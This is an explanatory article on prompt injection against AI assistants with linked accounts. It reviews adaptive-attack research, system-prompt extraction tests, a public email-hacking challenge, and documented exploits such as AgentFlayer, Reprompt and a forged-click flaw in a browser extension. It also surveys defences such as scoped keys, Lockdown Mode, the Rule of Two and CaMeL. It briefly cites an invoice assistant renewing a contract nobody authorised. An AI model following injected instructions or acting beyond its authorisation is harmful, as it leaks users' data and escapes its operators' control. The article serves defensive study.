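The remedy for SQL injection, called a parameterised query, works without recognising attacks, so it is equally effective against new ones. Suppose a library's website has a box where visitors type an author's surname. The programmer writes the search command in advance and leaves a blank for the surname. The database determines what the command will do before it fills in the blank. If a visitor types a command to delete the catalogue, the database searches for an author with that name and finds no match.

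A language model has no place reserved only for data. David C describes detection, special training and the marking of data as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none.

The comparison can therefore mislead the people who know SQL injection best, who may install a product they expect to remove the problem and then stop worrying about it. David C warns buyers to beware of any product marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection, and wants organisations to manage it as a risk that will remain. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

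David C sees a parallel in how SQL injection and prompt injection spread. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came after a decade of breaches. David C warns that a similar wave of attacks may follow now because companies are building language models into most of their software.

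### Ten poisoned files in a million

Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 files, 10 of them poisoned, and its filter catches 99% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The filter will flag about 10 poisoned files and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

This happens because poisoned files are rare. If one file in 100 were poisoned, the same filter would flag 9,900 poisoned files and 9,900 harmless ones, so half of the alarms would be real. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of both, 99% of the alarms would be real. A buyer who hears only the laboratory figure will expect far fewer false alarms than the filter produces in everyday use.

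If an employee spends a minute checking each of the company's 10,000 flagged files, it takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to find ten attacks. If the software blocks flagged files automatically, the assistant can't use one in every hundred harmless files, and users may not know that anything is missing. For real alarms to equal false ones, the filter would have to flag only one harmless file in 100,000. The operator can require a higher score before the software blocks a file, but then more attacks will get through.

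A rate of ten in a million is plausible. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions of any kind for AI systems on about that share of web pages, though the right figure for linked accounts is unknown.

### A hundred tries

An attacker whose first message fails can send another. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%.

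The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, and often they aren't. A phrase list returns the same result for the same file every time, so sending that file 100 times is no better than sending it once. An attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure, or worse by attracting attention. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their method, and that a company that logs failed tool calls may catch them while they are still practising.

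Measured success rates can fall far below the formula's estimates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used very strong attacks on an older Anthropic model. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The gap is probably because some test tasks were much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, and further attempts on the rest add little.

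So a success rate for one attempt is not enough to work out the rate for a hundred. Someone has to measure it.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought this far too easy. They took 12 recent defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking and tailored their attacks to each one. They used automated methods and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

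Two of the defences change the text that the model receives, one by marking off parts of it and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside material. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks succeeded against them, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Three of the four detectors let the adaptive attacker through more than 90% of the time, and the fourth did so 71% of the time. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded on every task.

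These rates measure how often a long search eventually succeeded, not the share of messages that worked, so they are not a forecast for ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether the defences could be beaten, not how much work it would take. The attackers had large computing budgets, and those who attacked the detectors could see each detector's score, so they knew how close a failed attempt had come. A stranger with only the victim's email address has neither advantage. However, a determined attacker can often practise on a copy of the product first, as Aim's researchers did with Copilot for about three months.

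Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to install and they stop some careless or unskilled attackers.

How long a defence lasts also matters. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, using more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. They put three secrets into a chatbot's hidden instructions and had a second AI system try to extract them through conversation. The attacking system sent ten messages in each round, kept the most successful and rewrote them for the next. Both systems ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

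The chatbot soon revealed all its secrets when it had no defence. None of the defended versions did so in the first 25 rounds, although most had begun to leak some. Deep and colleagues then let the attacks continue for up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round in which nearly everything leaked |
|---|---|
| Phrase list plus classifier | 39 |
| Written security rules | 49 |
| Marks around the user's text | 84 |
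| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |

For a long time the attacker got nothing or a scrap of the instructions, and then a single round produced almost all of them. The defence that lasted longest leaked no more than a fragment in its first 250 messages, so a company that stopped testing there would have thought it nearly perfect.

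One defence, an output filter that blocked any answer containing text from the hidden instructions, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or combined with the others. But both the filter and the software that counted leaks searched only for exact copies of the secrets. If the chatbot had spelled a secret out letter by letter, the filter would have missed it and the count would still have been zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses reworded and encoded secrets. The filter also needs a list of the secrets in advance, which is practical for three passwords but much harder for everything in a mailbox.

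With the other defences combined and no output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none of the leaks the software detected included a secret.

The attacker in these tests was the user, who typed into the chat and read every answer. Someone who plants instructions in a file usually learns nothing unless the attack works, so the round counts do not apply to poisoned files. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend its product in the paper.

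An unfamiliar attack can succeed without a long search. Ye and colleagues found that plain injected commands mostly failed, but disguising the same command in a form new to the models made it succeed 56 to 70% of the time. In a separate chat test, they rewrote the disguise in a different style but kept its argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%, so most of the effect came from the style. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports that an older technique worked in 4 of 136 attempts on one ChatGPT model and a new one in 121 of 168.

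### Six thousand emails and no leak

The best counterevidence comes from a public challenge in which the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his AI assistant, Fiu, and try to make it reveal the contents of a secrets file. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails without getting Fiu to leak the secrets. They posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages.

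Fiu's defence was a few lines of written warning, the kind that failed by round 49 in the tests by Deep and colleagues. The model may explain the different result. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval saw that its reasoning kept referring back to the warning.

This is a substantial result. If each of the 6,000 emails had independently had even a one in 1,000 chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The emails were also written by people trying to win a prize, rather than taken from a researcher's fixed list.

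But the participants could learn very little from their failures. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply, because answering every email would have cost too much. Getting a reply was part of the challenge, and at least one participant seems to have managed it, since Irarrázaval quotes Fiu's answer. Each person sent about three emails on average, while Deep's attacking system sent hundreds of messages and learned from them. Irarrázaval thinks 20 emails back and forth would be more dangerous than 20 separate ones, and would have let Fiu answer them all if funds were unlimited.

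The volume of attacks also made Fiu more cautious. At first it read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval then had it handle each email separately. After about 500 emails, Fiu noted in its memory that the messages were probably part of a security exercise. An assistant reading a normal mailbox gets no such hint, because one poisoned message may arrive among hundreds of real ones.

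The challenge tested one model and one kind of theft. An email that asks about a file of secrets is suspicious in itself. An attack that put a false deadline in a summary or changed the bank account on an invoice would not have counted as a success. Irarrázaval suspects that smaller models would have done worse, which fits the poor results of small models in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues.

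Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 emails, but Anthropic's own tests show that its resistance to attacks depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted programming environment the attacks failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. Extra safeguards lowered that to 57.1%.

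Irarrázaval ended up less worried about prompt injection but still would not trust an AI agent with unlimited permissions, and both views fit the evidence.

### Do better-trained models change the answer?

Newer models resist these attacks considerably better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-based test scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

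The numbers don't fully support the headline. Even if one scenario in 100 were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about a quarter of the time. Gray Swan's 2.0% is low, but an attacker can write to many people. If that rate held for real mailboxes, which nobody has shown, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 10,000 people would succeed with about 200 of them.

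Results also vary with how the instructions arrive. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when testers typed the attack into the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, as it does with poisoned files and emails.

A model that improves against one kind of attack may remain weak against others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved a record score on an external injection benchmark but is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A fraudster who pretends to be from the IT department relies on such a claim. In Anthropic's tests of models working as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those requests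 came from the user, not from a planted document, but in attacks such as Reprompt the attacker's words also arrive as if the user had typed them.

Companies are hard to compare because they publish different information. In a comparison from about June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and, for several of them, showed how the attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, which covered connectors, the part of ChatGPT that matters most here, but was based on known attacks. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

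Better training has therefore made these attacks less likely to succeed, but it has not removed the risk. A stranger who sends one crude instruction to a leading model will now usually fail, and that may be enough protection for someone with little to steal. But the published scores come mostly from tests with a limited number of attempts, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such scores can quickly collapse when attackers adapt. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, developers should not count on identifying every malicious input, and should design systems to limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

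## What protects linked accounts when filters fail?

Some defences assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what happens next. They restrict what the assistant can reach, put ordinary software between the model and any serious action, or close the routes data can leave by. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that is still possible with these limits in place. Each limit also removes something people wanted from the assistant.

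### Smaller and shorter permissions

OpenAI recommends a separate key for each task instead of the one lasting key that a connector usually keeps. When an employee asks for something, the company's software records who asked and what the task covers. The assistant's software exchanges that record for a short-lived key to one service and one kind of action, and keeps the key out of the text the model reads.

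Keys like these would have stopped Check Point's demonstration, in which hidden instructions made ChatGPT read a Gmail account while it answered a question unrelated to email. ChatGPT would have had no key to Gmail for that task. The keys help less when the attacker wants something the task requires access to, such as the bank statements in a mailbox that the assistant is sorting.

It is hard to work out how much access each task needs. If the assistant gets too little, it stops halfway and has to request more, and OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards less supervised tools. A company also can't leave the decision to a model that has already read a stranger's text, because the text may cause the model to request more access than the task requires.

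Google's Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated workflows, gives each workflow its own identity with only some of its owner's permissions, according to GAT Labs, which sells software to Workspace administrators. An administrator can withdraw one of those permissions, such as access to Drive, without removing the rest.

### Checks in ordinary software

An assistant can do the wrong thing without exceeding its permissions. In OpenAI's example, an assistant that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price within the limit, but nobody authorised the assistant to enter into a contract.

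OpenAI recommends putting checks outside the model, as close as possible to the action. For example, a payment system can enforce a spending limit and a code repository can reject unsafe changes, whatever the assistant has read. A second model can review doubtful cases and recommend that a person look at them, but OpenAI advises companies never to rely on that review alone to prevent actions that must not happen automatically.

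A working check that compared email addresses would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. Such checks also block honest people whose situation doesn't fit the rule. Those people need a slower procedure, probably one that ends with a person reviewing their case.

Software enforces only the rules its developers wrote. The image allowlists in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, for example, failed because their rules did not cover forwarded requests.

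### Closing the exit routes

AgentFlayer and EchoLeak would both have failed if the assistant had displayed no pictures from the web. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes further. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request out of OpenAI's network. It also can't download files for analysis, carry out long research tasks or operate websites for the user, and it may not show pictures in its answers.

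OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does not keep malicious instructions out. Its help page warns that a poisoned file can still cause a wrong answer. The Decoder accurately called the mode "a band-aid, not a fix", but blocking the image would still have prevented the theft of the keys in the AgentFlayer attack.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also stops the assistant from accessing outside services live or making changes in linked accounts when doing so would conflict with the mode's protections. Someone who linked a mailbox to ask about this morning's messages therefore loses much of the benefit. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users and recommends it for people such as executives and security staff.

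In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to be more careful about letting the assistant write than letting it read, because an attacker may be able to see what it writes. For example, if the assistant adds a salary to a planning document that a supplier can open, the salary has leaked even though nobody sent an email. OpenAI therefore recommends allowing changes only where the administrator is confident that no untrusted person will see them.

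OpenAI does not promise that the mode stops every leak. It does not affect network access in Codex, the company's programming assistant, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. The bypass that Check Point found, since fixed, relied on web page previews, which few people would think of as a way for data to leave.

### The Agents Rule of Two

An assistant whose job includes sending email can't do without an exit route. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to decide what else to give up. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

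- A: it processes untrustworthy text.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's list resembles Willison's three conditions for a leak, but property C includes changes, so the rule also covers an instruction to delete files. A new session starts without the text the model read before. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

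Meta explains the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam email instructs it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this in any of three ways:

| What the developer restricts | Effect on the attack | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A: Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
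| B: Email-Bot has no access to the real inbox | It finds nothing worth stealing | Most of the reason for having it |
| C: Email-Bot writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The message to the attacker does not go out | Replies to new contacts while the user is away |

Meta suggests limiting an assistant to email from trusted senders, such as close friends. This does not fully protect linked accounts, because a thief who takes over a friend's mailbox can send email from it.

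A session may also exchange one property for another. For instance, an assistant can research a subject on the open web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It must not regain that ability for the rest of the session, because untrusted text from the web is still in its context.

Another of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that visits only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. The same restriction on loading images would have stopped AgentFlayer, in which ChatGPT composed an image address containing the stolen keys.

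Meta published the rule in October 2025, five months before it launched the support assistant that attackers used to take over Instagram accounts. That assistant had all three properties: it accepted requests from unidentified people, worked on account recovery and could start a password reset. The rule therefore required a reliable check, but the check that should have compared the email addresses did not work, which shows that a design can nominally follow the rule and still depend entirely on one piece of code.

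Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent less serious results, such as false information in an answer. The rule therefore does not stop Barracuda's invoice emails, even though false payment details in a summary could cost a company a lot of money.

### One assistant, redesigned in three steps

Suppose a sales manager at a furniture company wants an assistant to summarise overnight customer emails and find the company's files on each order. In the simplest design, one session reads the emails, searches the files and sends replies, which together meet all three conditions for a leak. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant look up another customer's price list and send it to a stranger.

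The developer can split the work into three steps, each with its own session:

| Step | Text from outsiders | Private data | Can send or change anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise one email | Yes | That email only | No |
| Find the order's files | No, only a checked order number | Yes | No |
| Reply to the customer | No | Yes | Yes, after the manager approves |

In the first step, the model reads one email and produces a summary and an order number. It has no search tool, and the software displays the summary as plain text, without links or pictures. Each email gets its own session, so a poisoned email can't distort the summary of another.

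Ordinary software then checks that the order number has the right number of digits and that the order belongs to the customer on file under the sender's address. Only the number goes on to the second step, which searches folders that only employees can edit. Passing on the summary as well could carry the attacker's instructions into that step, which would defeat the purpose of separating the steps.

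In the third step, the manager reads the summary and the files, then tells the assistant what to write. The session that drafts the reply has access to the manager's instructions and the order's files, but not the email. The software locks the recipient to the customer's address on file, shows the manager the whole message and sends it only after the manager approves it.

If the poisoned email arrives again, the model in the first step may follow its instructions, but it can't search for a price list. It can return another customer's order number, which the software rejects because the sender doesn't match. An attacker who controls a real customer's mailbox would pass that check, but the search would then show that customer's files to the manager, not to the attacker.

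The email can still cause the assistant to write a false summary. If the summary gives new bank details, the manager may believe them, so the company needs to confirm any such change by calling a number it already has.

The redesigned assistant is also less useful. It finds nothing for a customer who forgets the order number, and it ignores folders that customers can edit, where some relevant drawings may be. No reply can go out unless the manager is present. The steps also must not share a memory, because instructions planted in the first could reappear in the second.

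### CaMeL

The furniture company's developer knew in advance which steps the work required, but a general assistant receives requests that nobody foresaw. CaMeL, a research system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has a model write the steps for each new request before the system reads any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and extends it.

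Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and email him that the meeting is at three.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and passes them to a second model, the "quarantined" one, which has no tools and can only return an address.
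3. The software stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before it sends the message, the software checks the tags against a policy, for example that a recipient's address must come from a trusted source. It then allows the action or blocks it.

If an attacker has posted instructions in the channel, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can't add a step to the program. This is close to the remedy for SQL injection. The quarantined model could still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which would make the program send the right message to the wrong person. The policy blocks this because the address is tagged as coming from the channel.

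CaMeL would probably have stopped AgentFlayer, because a program for summarising a document would not need to search Google Drive. It would not have stopped Reprompt, which put the attacker's words in the user's request, because CaMeL's planning model treats that request as trusted.

The main limitation is that a tag records where an address came from but not whether it is correct, so the policy in the example would also block Bob's real address unless the user confirmed it. CaMeL also handles requests such as "do what Bob asks in his email" poorly, because the planning model has to write the program without access to the email's contents.

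Google DeepMind's researchers reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test set for assistants with tools, compared with 84% for an assistant without this protection. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed only 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks in them. In 22 cases the program was allowed to run but did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger planning model might have avoided. Most of the other 26 were legitimate tasks that the security policies blocked. The group did not test an unprotected assistant, so its result does not show how many more tasks the assistant would have completed without CaMeL.

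CaMeL checks an action against its policy only when the program reaches that action, so a long task can fail at the last step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to analyse a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about where data will go.

CaMeLoT adds a check before anything runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, and a verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a policy. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. Policies can also govern the order of events, such as requiring approval before the assistant disconnects a computer from the network.

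Nikolaou and colleagues could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies this way. The others depend at least partly on information available only when the program runs. In a separate test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison is weak because the group chose policies that CaMeL was not built to express. CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave.

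### When a person has to approve

Most of these designs ask the user to approve an action when the software can't decide. Approval can stop an injected instruction just before it does damage, and it is little burden if requests are rare, but people approve frequent requests without reading them. Meta says a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning, and admits that approval doesn't work well for background tasks.

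The details in an approval request matter too. Users learn almost nothing from "Allow Gmail?" OpenAI advises companies to show what the assistant is about to do, what it will affect and where any data will go. An employee who sees that the assistant is about to send a salary summary to an unknown address has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong.

The software also has to verify that a person gave the approval. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's assistant work in web pages. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was genuine. Another extension in the same browser could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

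Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had turned on a mode in which Claude acts without asking, because the reading then happens silently. The finding was a demonstration, with no known victims. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

The flaw was in the extension, not the model, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have helped. The extension should start a task only after verifying that the click came from the user. For serious actions, the request for approval should also appear where other extensions can't interact with it. Until these changes are made, every extension a person installs may be able to use the assistant's access to their accounts.

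### Google's layers and the new rules for Gmail

Google combines several of these defences in Gemini for Workspace, its assistant for Gmail, Docs and other office programs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules that make the assistant ask for confirmation, clean up web addresses and limit which tools it can combine. Google can change these rules through a settings update, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also uses classifiers and written instructions, and trains Gemini to ignore commands in the material it reads.

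When Google learns of a new attack, it generates variants and simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a given defence, which is a sensible way to find out what that defence contributes. But Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often without giving a rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the layers of defence work.

Those layers protect Google's own assistant. In November 2026, Google also announced controls on other companies' assistants in *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026). Until now, an assistant could reach Gmail or Drive through the same general interfaces as any other program. From 1 February 2027, assistants must go through servers that Google runs for them, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other services.

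Google's Workspace MCP servers require the user's confirmation before an assistant sends email, changes who can open a Drive file or makes bulk edits, according to *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026). They also provide audit logs and controls for administrators. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that under Google's terms, developers must delete a user's Workspace data when the user disconnects, may not train models on it, and may have to discard search indexes built from it after 30 days. An assistant that answers questions about last year's contracts would then have to rebuild its index every month.

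The required confirmations would have stopped an assistant that tried to email a mailbox's contents to a stranger, but not AgentFlayer, which sent no email and changed nothing in Drive. The logs might have helped afterwards by showing that ChatGPT had searched for keys when the user had asked for a summary.

Developers and business customers objected within days, as The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported. Parekh relays several of their complaints:

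- Joshua McKenty, chief executive of the security company Polyguard, uses one outside assistant to sort his Gmail and another to draft replies. He said Google risks driving away its most active users, and he worries that Google's own assistants will end up with privileges that others lack.
- Peter Liu, co-founder of Compound, which makes assistants for financial services, has to rebuild his product's link to Google Calendar. He thinks Google wants everyone on its servers so that it can restrict what assistants do.
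- Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the firm might have to leave Gmail altogether.

Google told The Information that the change protects users' data and its own infrastructure from automated misuse, and that its own assistants are subject to the same rules. From April, developers who run assistants on a large scale will also have to pay $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, before discounts. Parekh reports that Google expects more than 99% of active developers to stay within the free allowance, so the restrictions matter more than the price for most of them.

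The objections about competition had some basis. On 26 November Smith found that the Gmail server could search mail and write drafts, but could send, reply or forward only for approved partners. Anthropic's connector already advertised all three. An independent developer would have had to tell customers that only a large company's assistant could answer their email. *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that by the next day Google's documentation included all three.

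The missing functions had made accounts safer, since an assistant that can't send mail lacks one of the most obvious ways to get data out. Once it can send mail, the protection depends on users reading what they confirm. The rules also rely partly on developers' honesty. Smith notes that developers declare for themselves whether their software is an AI assistant, and Google can suspend those who disguise one. Criminals are unlikely to declare theirs, but the attacks on linked accounts described so far used well-known assistants that would have had to comply.

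### What users and administrators can do now

People can start by disconnecting every account they don't need the assistant to read. When a file comes from someone they don't know, they can ask for the summary in a chat without linked accounts, where hidden instructions can reach much less data. Requiring permission for reading as well as for changes makes sense for a mailbox or a folder with passwords. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the web. Its Lockdown Mode is a reasonable choice for anyone who handles other people's secrets.

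Before approving an action, users should check the recipient and the content, and refuse anything unrelated to what they asked for. They should confirm new payment details through a channel other than the email or its summary. Removing unused browser extensions and keeping Claude's mode for acting without asking switched off both reduce the risk that Manifold found. The Instagram case showed that two-factor authentication on the accounts themselves protects even people who never use an assistant.

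Administrators need a list of the assistants in use that records who is responsible for each one, what data it can reach and what it can do without approval. OpenAI recommends reviewing that list whenever a connector changes, because a read-only connector may gain the ability to write. Gmail's new sending functions are a current example, and administrators can keep them off until someone decides who needs them.

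OpenAI also advises companies to test assistants with malicious instructions inside otherwise useful documents, and to check the affected system to see whether anything was changed or sent out. Incident responders should practise stopping the assistant and cancelling its keys as separate steps, because a key can remain valid after the task has ended. They also need logs of who gave the assistant its task, which tools it used and where it sent data.
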